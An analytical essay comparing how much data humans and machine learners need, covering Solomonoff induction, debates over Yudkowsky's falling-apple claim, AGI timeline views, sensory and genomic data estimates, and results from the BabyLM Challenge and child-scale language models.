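Solomonoff induction starts with every possible computer program and treats each one as a theory of how a sequence of bits was produced. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations. As the data arrive, the method discards each program whose output disagrees with them. It then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the programs that remain.

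Suppose the sequence so far is 01 repeated ten times. "Print 01 forever" is a very short program. "Print these twenty bits, then print zeros" also fits the sequence, but it has to contain the twenty bits. If that makes it twenty bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first program's, and the method predicts with near certainty that the pattern will continue.

Real data are rarely so regular, so suppose that the true process only fixes the probability of each bit. Let q be the true probability that the next bit is a one, and p the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. The squared error of that prediction is (p − q)². Solomonoff proved that, added up over the whole endless sequence,

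expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

The proof starts with the true program, which is in the vote with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The method therefore gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. So the method's total loss can exceed that of someone who knows the true process by at most K × ln 2. By a standard inequality, the expected squared error is at most half of this excess, which gives the formula.

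If K is one million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the total can't exceed about 347,000, however long the sequence runs. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the ideal learner should make at most about 35 million predictions that are off by 0.1 or more. The 100 million words that a child encounters contain roughly 500 million letters, or 4 billion bits in ordinary computer storage. The ideal learner should be off by that much on fewer than one in a hundred of those bits.

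This seems to strongly support the idea that far less data could be enough, but the support depends heavily on K, which nobody knows for human language and the world people talk about. If K were 100 million bits, still only 12.5 megabytes, the limit would rise to about 3.5 billion such errors, nearly one for each of the child's 4 billion bits. The formula would then guarantee almost nothing about learning from a childhood's worth of words, although the method might do much better than that guarantee.

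K also depends on the programming language. One with English grammar built in allows much shorter programs for English text, so the choice of language brings the learner's prior knowledge back into the calculation. And the formula limits the total error but not when the errors happen, so a learner could do well for years and then make mistakes on something it hadn't seen before.

The larger problem is that no computer can carry out the method. Some programs run forever without producing their next bit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. One could discard any program that takes too long, but the method would still have to consider every program of each length, and the number of programs exactly a million bits long has 301,030 digits. The theorem therefore limits how much data an ideal learner needs, but not how much computation it uses. A practical machine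 can check only a tiny selection of theories, and may need much more data to make up for the ones it leaves out.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim about what an ideal learner could do comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It imagines a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale. One night some of the stars start to brighten and dim in a pattern that turns out to be a message containing pictures. Teams of physicists and codebreakers study every bit of it, and after a frame or two they have worked out principles comparable to Galileo's law of falling bodies. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that even Einstein wasted most of his evidence, and that a mind which thought faster and better could learn much more from the same observations.

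He then made a bolder claim about real physics. He said a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly about probabilities and watched the world through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still prefer Newton's theory at that point.

Three uncompressed color frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits. One defender of the claim guessed that a program for general relativity would fit in a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, so the amount of data isn't the obstacle. But most of the bits in the frames describe the apple's color and the background, and very few have anything to do with gravity.

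At 30 frames a second, an apple released in the first frame has fallen about 5 millimeters by the second and 22 millimeters by the third. An observer can calculate an acceleration from these three positions. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the observer can't check that the acceleration is constant until the fourth frame. Relativity changes Newton's prediction near the Earth's surface by about one part in a billion. Over 22 millimeters, that difference is less than the width of an atom, so no webcam could record it.

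titotal, a blogger who works in computational physics, called the claim wrong, or at least misleading, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In the discussions that followed, critics pointed out that many other theories fit so few observations equally well. Newton's theory also takes far fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's. Three frames give no hint that light has a finite speed or that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, which are among the facts that led physicists towards relativity. The defenders replied that an ideal learner would use everything in the picture, including the shading and the background, and that very few short programs could reproduce all of it.

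Under Solomonoff's weighting, if two programs fit the frames equally well and the one for general relativity is 100 bits longer, about the length of a twelve-letter word, its weight is smaller by a factor of roughly 10³⁰. The theory is still "under consideration" in one sense, but so is every other theory that a program can express, and they all were before the webcam was switched on. So for a perfect reasoner Yudkowsky's claim is true but trivial, unless he meant that the frames would make relativity stand out from the other theories, which nothing in them seems able to do.

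*Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* discusses an attempt to support the claim with a real program, which had rediscovered physical laws from measurements. A critic noted that the program's designers had told it to look for quantities that stay constant, and had chosen the situation because that advice would work there. Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it didn't support what he had said.

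A weaker version of his view holds up. People usually learn much less from their observations than they could, and a learner that considered more theories and weighed them better would need fewer examples. With a few more frames, it could reasonably settle on constant acceleration. But however intelligent it was, it couldn't choose between theories that predict the same frames, and would have to wait for different evidence or collect it.

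### Sudden progress or a long wait

People who agree that current models are missing something basic can still disagree about what will happen next. Byrnes thinks the missing method will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", though he says that nobody knows. He expects the change to be abrupt. Once a brain-like method does anything impressive, he thinks it will take at most about 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in almost every field). That might take two years, or no extra time if a single training run gets all the way to superintelligence.

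He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a good human player was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work. He argues that language models start quickly by imitating what people have written, but are then harder to improve. A brain-like learner would not have that head start, so it would look useless for longer and then improve very quickly.

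Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than one in a thousand. Bouchard defines general intelligence as requiring the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't count. Much human work has also left too few records for a slow learner to study. For instance, there are hardly any transcripts of psychotherapy, because the sessions are private. Language models have proved new theorems since the essay was written, so its claim that they had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field is out of date. But the shortage of records remains a problem for any learner that needs thousands of examples.

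In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six problems scientists still have to solve, along with learning continuously and learning from video. Reaching AGI will take as long as solving all six, which Bouchard thinks is very unlikely to happen within five to ten years. Beyond that, Bouchard sees no way to tell whether it will take 30 years or 120.

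The gap between children and models shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how hard that improvement is to find. Falling costs give some support to Byrnes. One estimate from 2025 put the price of 3×10²³ FLOP, roughly a childhood's worth of brain computation, at about $200,000, so many research groups can now afford to test new methods at that scale. But they still need to know what to test, and Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them remain toy models with no practical use.

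## The case that people only seem to learn from little

Byrnes, Patel and Sutskever all think people learn better than models do. The blogger Samuel Knoche thinks this advantage is mostly an illusion. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that people usually compare a person who already knows a great deal with a network that starts with nothing. In his view, childhood is something like pretraining, and driving lessons only fine-tune what a person has already learned.

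Knoche accepts that some of the gap remains. He thinks that today's language models lack some useful methods, such as practicing inside a learned simulator of the world, and that the brain also benefits from its size. But most of the methods that would close the rest of the gap use more computation for each example. He therefore doubts that Byrnes's gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI, and expects the training to take at least a thousand times more computing. He also thinks that Bouchard has no good reason to expect a long wait, since the missing methods look fairly familiar.

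### What a player brings to a new game

A child who seems to learn to recognize dogs from a single example has already spent years learning about objects, faces, fur, movement and what adults mean when they point, as thogiti points out in *The Trap of the Three Buckets*. The child has nearly formed the category and only needs to attach the word "dog" to it. A quick learner assumes that some patterns are likelier than others. This helps only if the world fits those assumptions, so no learner can be quick in every possible world.

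In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such assumptions help players. They built several versions of a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. The route to the door was the same in every version, and most versions changed only how things looked. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, told them to use the arrow keys and didn't explain the goal.

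| Change to the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| The background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with ice cream in place of spikes, for example | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
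| The background misleads, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects, among many dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The true average for that version is probably above 20 minutes, because the slowest players were presumably the most likely to quit.

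In Dubey and colleagues' game, knowing what a key is for helped players less than the much more basic expectation that anything that stands out from the background is worth investigating. Infants have a simple notion of objects by about two months, start to group similar things at three to five months, and recognize particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues noticed that this order roughly matches the order of importance in the game.

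Such knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game with a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The experiment clearly supports Knoche, but it leaves a large part of people's advantage unexplained. In a smaller version of the platform game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, and about 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million either way. The new textures therefore reduced people's advantage from a factor of roughly 1,300 to roughly 600. Even an elevenfold slowdown, like the one in the larger game, would have left people ahead by a factor of more than a hundred.

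Knoche can answer that players of the disguised game still had a large head start. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that games have goals. When the researchers also changed the direction of gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can remove everything an adult learned in childhood, so this method can't show how much of the advantage would remain without it.

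### A program with built-in ideas about objects

The opposite experiment gives a machine some of what people know. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a program called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games.

EMPA doesn't look at the screen. It receives a list of the objects, where they are and which of them touch. It assumes that a game consists of several kinds of object, with rules for how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds meet, and what counts as winning or losing. Each possible set of rules is a theory of the game, and EMPA weighs the theories by Bayes' rule:

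probability of a theory after some play ∝ probability of those events under the theory × probability of the theory before play

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". EMPA then plans ways to bring together kinds of object that it hasn't yet observed touching, because those contacts are the most informative. Once it has a good theory, it uses the theory as a simulator to test moves before making them in the game.

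With ten kinds of object, the program's language can describe more than 3.6×10³⁷ games. If all these games were equally likely, singling out the right one would take only about 125 bits of information. A few minutes of play, with a few hundred moves, can plausibly supply that much.

The researchers scored each player by

learning efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

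A player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the score of a player who needs 250,000 steps to win two levels. EMPA scored between a tenth of and ten times the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of the games. DDQN, a standard reinforcement learning program that started with a blank network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of them.

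So a machine can match people's speed on these games if someone gives it the right concepts. But EMPA's concepts fit these games unusually well, because it writes its theories in part of the language the designers used to write the games. The true rules were therefore always among the theories it could consider. It also didn't have to learn to pick out objects from pixels.

EMPA also learns differently from a neural network, which makes it hard to separate the value of its knowledge from the value of its method. One reader of Knoche's post objected that EMPA therefore offers no evidence about neural networks. Another replied that it shows how well an ordinary, known method can do with good assumptions. The researchers' tests suggest that both knowledge and method matter. When they replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves, it failed badly on many games, even though it still had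 its knowledge of objects and goals. They attribute the human version of that knowledge to "evolution, development and culture", but don't estimate how much came from each.

### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Driving is a harder test because nobody can write down all the concepts a driver needs. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He says that even if the teenager's roughly 16 earlier years count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

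A 16-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours, which is 4,000 times the roughly 20 hours of driving practice. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for about 10 billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

Waymo has used over 300,000 times as much experience as 20 hours of lessons provide, and Tesla about 17 million times as much. Compared with 80,000 waking hours, the ratios fall to about 80 for Waymo and 4,000 for Tesla. Patel's range therefore fits Tesla but looks too high for Waymo.

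None of these ratios is very reliable. A company doesn't train on every mile its cars cover, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Much of childhood has nothing to do with roads. The companies also need a car that crashes less often than an average driver, whereas teenagers who have just passed their test crash more often. Still, the choice of when to start counting changes the ratios by a factor of 4,000, which is as large as the gap that remains in Tesla's case.

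In the comments on his post, Knoche partly disputed Byrnes's claim that no known program could drive well after 18 years of general experience and 30 hours in a car. The program EfficientZero V2 learns video games partly by planning in its own model of them. Knoche thinks a much larger version, with perhaps two years of varied driving experience and a few ordinary improvements, would have about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person. If he means two years without a break, that's about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's practice but about a fifth of the hours a 16-year-old has been awake.

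He adds that the program would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's present car computers, which have 16 gigabytes. That might explain why nobody has built such a car, but not why nobody has trained such a program in a data center and published the result. Knoche also concedes that researchers still lack some ideas about how to build a world model whose lessons carry over to new situations. He and Byrnes agree more on this point than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about how unfamiliar the missing ideas will be.

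Patel also gives the example of controlling an unfamiliar body. People learn to steer a robot arm or a humanoid robot by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complicated, open-ended work. But the person already knows how to see, how to judge distance and what the task is, and needs to learn only how the controls move the robot. A program has to learn much more than that from the demonstrations, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one with driving lessons.

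### How much a child sees

The count of 100 million words leaves out everything that a child sees, hears and touches. In 2024 Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data reaches a child's brain by the age of four. He assumed that the two optic nerves together contain 2 million fibers, that each carries 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

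2,000,000 × 10 × 57,600,000 ≈ 1.15×10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.15 petabytes

For a language model, he assumed 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each, which is 20 terabytes. On these figures, the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model. By age 12, the ratio would be about 170 under the same assumptions.

Knoche accepts the general idea but corrects several of the numbers. The most important is the rate for each fiber. A 2006 study by Koch and colleagues measured signals from the eyes of guinea pigs and estimated that a human eye, with about a million fibers, sends roughly 10 million bits a second. That's 10 bits per fiber, where LeCun had 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so Knoche counts the second eye as adding only a fifth. With 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the new total is

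1,200,000 × 10 × 200,000,000 = 2.4×10¹⁵ bits, or 300 terabytes

Training sets have also grown since LeCun's estimate. The largest that Knoche lists for an openly available model has 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes at 2 bytes per token. The child has then received about 4 times as much data as the model.

The ratio rises to about 15 if one counts information instead of storage. Text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a four-letter token contains about 4 bits but takes up 16. However, this figure overstates the child's data relative to the text, because it removes repetition only from the text. The 300 terabytes still include a great deal of it, such as every second spent looking at the same wall.

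The total for all the senses is even less certain. One reader of Knoche's post cited a 2024 paper that put it at about a billion bits a second, over 80 times Knoche's rate for sight alone. Patel, by contrast, thinks all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than a modern training set contains.

The disagreement comes largely from the choice of unit. Suppose a model represents a picture with 300 tokens, and a child takes in one new picture a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, the child would take in 60 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. At 24 pictures a second, the total would be about 1.4 trillion. These estimates can show that a child's data isn't small, but not that it's worth more than a library of text, because there is no agreed way to compare a second of sight with a sentence.

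Byrnes objects that the comparison also leaves out the pictures and video that leading models train on. That's fair, and counting them would reduce the child's advantage further.

### People who can't see or hear

Byrnes and Patel raise a more serious objection, which doesn't depend on units. People born blind grow up as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at things that directly need sight. Byrnes thinks over 99% of the data entering the brain is visual, although he hasn't checked the figure carefully. If he is right, a child blind from birth receives less than 3 of Knoche's 300 terabytes by age 12. That is much less than the 80 terabytes of text in a large training set, yet the child still learns to talk, plan and reason.

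Knoche thinks that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might double the total. By his figures, a blind child would keep about half of it. The case of blind people is therefore much stronger evidence if Byrnes has the proportions right, but nobody has measured those proportions well.

Deafblind people are a stronger example, because they lack both senses that carry most information from a distance. But complete deafblindness from birth is rare and often comes with other medical conditions, so there are few clear cases. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. By then a child has had thousands of waking hours to learn about objects, people and the sound of speech.

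Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully capable adults. The lower count is doubtful for children whose parents sign fluently, since signing conveys ideas about as fast as speech. Many other deaf children get little language they can follow in their first years, and they often have lasting trouble with language. Their difficulties show that early language matters a good deal, even if the exact amount doesn't.

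One defense of the sensory argument is that the senses provide overlapping information. A blind child learns by touch that a cup has an inside, stays where someone left it and falls when pushed. The child also chooses what to examine. thogiti compares a baby dropping a spoon to someone running an experiment, because an action can distinguish between explanations that would all fit a passive recording. A few thousand hours of handling objects may therefore teach more than many terabytes of pictures.

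That's a plausible explanation of why blind children do so well, but accepting it means dropping the argument from volume. If people can lose most of the data with little effect on their intelligence, the petabytes weren't what made the difference. The remaining claim is that some experience of a physical world, through any sense, gives words a meaning that text alone supplies very slowly.

### What fits in a genome

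Evolution is the usual explanation for any human abilities that childhood experience doesn't account for. On this view, billions of years of selection were the real pretraining, and each child starts from the result.

Patel replies that the result wouldn't fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is right if each base pair takes a whole byte.) Even at half a byte each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 800 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the genome.

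The brain's wiring is larger still. Specifying which of its 86 billion neurons a connection leads to takes about 36 bits, and the brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections, so a full wiring list would fill about 450 terabytes, as much data as 600,000 genomes. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and concludes that heredity can't specify a whole nervous system in advance. It predicts that animals with smaller genomes relative to their brains depend more on learning after birth.

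So children aren't born with anything like the parameters of a trained language model. But the genome may still be large enough to explain why children need so few words. It can hold 12 times the 500 million or so bits in a childhood's worth of words. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. Even so, if a tenth helped prepare the brain for learning, that tenth could hold about as much information as all the words.

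The length of the instructions also has little to do with how hard they were to find. A six-digit lock combination can take up to a million tries to find. Natural selection tested the instructions for building a brain on every ancestor over hundreds of millions of years, and all that testing could have produced a short list of good assumptions.

### Wiring, learning rules and rewards

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the genomic bottleneck to criticize attempts to build AI from data alone. As *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* summarizes the idea, animals inherit biases that hold a compressed form of what worked for their ancestors. The genome can't list every neural connection, so it has to encode rules for making them.

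*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes artificial networks built on this principle. Molecules on the surface of real neurons help determine which neurons connect. In the artificial version, a small "genomic" network serves the same purpose by generating the connection strengths of a much larger network.

Suppose two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them. Each neuron gets a 10-bit label. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. With 50 internal units, it needs only about a thousand numbers of its own to produce all million strengths. A thousand numbers can't record a million unrelated values, so this works only when the strengths follow a pattern.

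*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared the two ways of setting connections in a network that gained new modules as it learned new tasks. When training set the connections directly, those for the most recent tasks were much less regular than the rest. When a small network generated them, they kept the same simple structure throughout. Simple structure often helps a network handle cases it wasn't trained on, but this study used small networks and artificial tasks, which are very different from a child learning English.

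Wiring can be useful before any learning. Dziennik.pl's *Czy sztuczna inteligencja może uczyć się jak ludzki mózg?* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed pictures to dozens of untrained networks and compared their responses with brain activity in people and other primates. Of the three designs they tried, only convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole picture, came close to the brain's patterns, and some came as close as networks trained on huge collections of images. An untrained convolutional network still can't name anything in a picture, but it starts with a helpful way of dividing the picture up.

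In the video game experiment, hiding the identity of objects made no difference to the reinforcement learning program, but the program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues suspect that the same design explains this, because the program used a convolutional network, which treats similar patterns similarly from the start.

The genome could also supply learning rules, such as one that strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends fire together. A single rule can govern billions of connections, so it takes up almost no room in the genome. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) is part of research that evolves such simple rules, in the hope that they will let a large network adapt better than one with fixed connections.

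Knoche doubts that a better learning rule explains much. Ordinary training relies on backpropagation, which works backward through a network's layers to find how each parameter should change. The brain almost certainly doesn't do this, but the alternatives neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy cells that can communicate only with their neighbors. Computer chips don't have those limits, and the alternatives haven't beaten the standard methods in tests on large networks. But Knoche's argument covers only rules already proposed, and Byrnes expects the answer to be something nobody has published.

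Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, proposes a third possibility in an interview with Patel. He thinks the most important thing evolution produced was a set of innate rewards. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the approval of other people direct a child's learning, whereas a language model in pretraining is trained only to predict the next token. Patel finds this more likely than inherited knowledge. An innate reward can take little information to specify and still have a large effect. An infant who likes looking at faces, for instance, will spend thousands of hours studying them, and faces are the most informative things in the room.

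A recent experiment with simulated robots somewhat supports this idea. Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* describes how researchers in Okinawa trained robots to carry out spoken-style commands. One group earned points only for completing a task. A second group also earned points when their predictions turned out wrong and when they moved in new ways. After 60,000 rounds of training, the first group succeeded 41% of the time and the second 85.1%. Partway through, the second group had strayed from their tasks as if playing, and their later improvement built on what they had learned then.

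Doubling a success rate is useful, but the effect is small compared with a gap of thousands of times. Rewards also don't fully explain how people generalize. A child who touches a hot stove will avoid the stove because of the pain, but may also become careful around irons and candles. As thogiti argues, the reward marks the event as important, and something else has to produce the general lesson. Byrnes has written a great deal about innate rewards, but according to Knoche, he too thinks most of the brain's advantage comes from elsewhere.

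Knoche regards the rewards as part of the answer, but a part that would be hard to reproduce. Each ancestor's life was one trial in the very long search that produced them, and engineers would have to replace that search with careful design or a great deal of computation. Curiosity may be simple enough to reproduce. The drives that make children want to please their parents or imitate older children are probably harder.

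### The cost of one more skill

Prior knowledge, the senses and evolution all give people a head start. In his best reply to the critics, Patel grants this but argues that, even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for evolution and a childhood, that doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs the work of hundreds of experts to learn each further skill.

In-context learning doesn't answer this, because a model doesn't keep what it learns that way. Knoche could argue instead that text gives a model the wrong kind of head start, since the model has never handled a cup or crossed a road. That would explain trouble with robots and cars, but it's a poor explanation for trouble with securities filings and market research, where a model trained on most of what people have published should have a better start than almost any new employee.

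Learning a skill that hardly anyone has written about would be a cleaner test. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI systems first match people at AI research, they will rely on the large amount of existing writing about transformers, the network design behind today's language models. When they discover a new technique, there will be no textbooks or blog posts about it. Human researchers wouldn't have any either, and the first people to work on transformers managed with one paper and some code.

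## What models learn from a child's share of language and sight

Most of the comparisons so far have been between children and models trained on trillions of words. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have tried a more direct test by training a network on about as many words as a child hears or, in some experiments, on the actual words spoken around one child. A few groups have done the same with what a child sees.

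### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train language models on no more than 100 million words. It also has a track with a limit of 10 million, which Warstadt and colleagues compare to the number of words a child hears in the first two to five years of life. Entrants can use any network design and training method.

The organizers supply a collection of text that resembles a child's input in some ways. In 2023, 56% of it came from speech, but only 5% was speech to children, because few transcripts were available. Film subtitles made up 31%, and Wikipedia, in ordinary and simplified English, made up another 25%. By 2025, speech to children made up 29% of the collection.

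The first contest used three main tests. BLiMP measures grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the house bark" and "The dogs near the house barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE measures understanding with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The organizers fine-tuned the models on each GLUE task because their own small models did little better than chance without it.

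The last test, MSGS, measures whether a model tends to learn grammatical rules or superficial ones. Suppose every sentence labeled "yes" during fine-tuning contains both an adjective and the word "the", and every sentence labeled "no" contains neither. The model could learn to label sentences by the adjective, which is a grammatical rule, or by the word "the", which is a superficial one. The test then uses sentences with only one of the two, such as "A big dog barked". A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

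| Model, 2023 | Words of training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million | 85 | 78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 10 million | 80 | 74 | 0.29 |
| Best standard design | 100 million | 75 | 70 | 0.13 |
| Best standard design | 10 million | 63 | 62 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | About 1.5 trillion | 84 | 84 | 0.26 |

ELC-BERT, from Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel at the University of Oslo, won both tracks. On grammar, it matched Llama 2, which was trained on about 15,000 times as much text, and the best entry scored only about 3% below people. Llama 2 did better on GLUE, even though it was given a few examples in its input while the small models were fine-tuned.

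ELC-BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Much of its success came from a design that combined several known improvements to the transformer, but it also made more than 450 passes over the 100 million words, processing over 45 billion words in total. For the smaller collection it made more than 2,000 passes. A child surely doesn't hear a whole childhood's conversation 450 times, though they may replay some memories during sleep. The result shows that 100 million words contain enough information for good judgments about grammar, though this method needed a great deal of computation to extract it.

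### Later rounds

Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, a related design that learns both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next word. As before, models that made more passes over their training data did better, which favored teams with more computers. In 2025 the organizers therefore limited entrants to ten passes over a full-sized collection.

The limit made progress harder to see. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores on a wider set of language tasks. The winner in the 100-million-word track was a diffusion model, which learns to fill in varying numbers of missing words. It scored 58.4, but the organizers had also retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules, and its best version scored 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the winner scored 58.3 and GPT-BERT scored 57.3, so GPT-BERT gained fewer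 than six points from ten times as much text.

Some of the 2025 models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, but they still fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE. After the first round, the organizers had thought human-level results were likely, "possibly within the next few years". That forecast looks about right for grammar but too optimistic for the rest.

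The 2025 contest also let small models learn from a larger one, somewhat as a child learns from a parent's reactions. In the winning entry, the small model completed a story, and a Llama model graded it for coherence, readability and creativity. Those grades served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The entry scored 54.4, well below GPT-BERT, which learned from its training text alone. Llama's grades are a poor substitute for a parent's reactions, because three numbers give a learner much less information than a spoken correction.

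Pictures have helped even less. Nobody beat the organizers' picture-and-text models in 2024, and the only team that tried in 2025 scored 49.0 on language tasks against the organizers' 55.8. A paper in *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on pictures as well as text tend to do worse on tests of language alone. This is some evidence against the idea that children need few words because they can see what people are talking about. But the contest used captioned photographs that were unrelated to one another, whereas a child watches one continuous scene and can pick things up. The organizers also think that supplying the pictures already processed may have held entrants back.

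In the fourth round, in 2026, the organizers merged the picture and interaction tracks into the main ones, according to the contest's website, BabyLM Challenge. They also removed offensive material from the text and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a report on one entry, says the tests still include BLiMP and parts of GLUE, along with tests of whether the same words are hard for a model as for human readers and whether it learns words in the same order as children.

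### The words of one household

Even the best BabyLM text is a mixture that no child ever heard. The BabyView project comes closer to what children actually see and hear. Families put small cameras on their children's heads at home, and software transcribes the speech. One release contains about 1,500 hours of video.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained separate models on the transcripts of 20 English-speaking families. The largest family's transcripts had about 726,000 tokens, little more than a month of speech at the average rate for American children, and all 20 together had 2.8 million. They tested grammar with Zorro, a set of sentence pairs like BLiMP's but with simpler words. They also scored how well the models agreed with people about which words are similar in meaning, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

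| Training text for GPT-2 | Tokens | Grammar (chance is 50%) | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 |
| Two families mixed | 728,000 | 59.6% | 0.06 |
| Twenty families mixed | 734,000 | 56.6% | 0.04 |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 0.15 |

The models' grammar improves steadily with more speech, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount, as it does for much larger models. Their grasp of meaning improves much more slowly. Mixing speech from different families made no consistent difference when the total amount stayed the same. With similar amounts of speech, models trained on some families' speech scored several points higher than models trained on others'. The more useful speech tended to have more varied grammar and more back-and-forth between child and adult.

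*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) looked more closely at mixing, using a larger release of the same recordings. Feng and Frank took 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, trained nine small models per home and tested every model on new speech from all 16. They measured error in bits per word, where one bit less means the model gives the correct words twice the probability on average.

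Every child's models predicted language from that child's own home better than language from other homes, by an average of 0.77 bits, or about 1.7 times the probability. About 95% of that advantage came from the 6% of tested words that were absent from the models' training data. Many of these were probably names of relatives and pets, family expressions and unusual objects, and some were transcription errors. A much simpler program that only counts short sequences of words produced almost the same pattern of similarities between homes. So the models had mostly learned the household's vocabulary, and there was no sign that some homes taught better grammar than others.

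When Feng and Frank drew the 100,000 words from 18 homes instead of one, the models got better at predicting speech from the whole group, by about 0.36 bits per word. Grammar scores showed no clear change. A repeat with 250,000 words gave a slight hint of better grammar under one scoring method, but not under the others. They didn't test the models on a home left out of training altogether, so it isn't clear that variety would help a model with speech from a new home.

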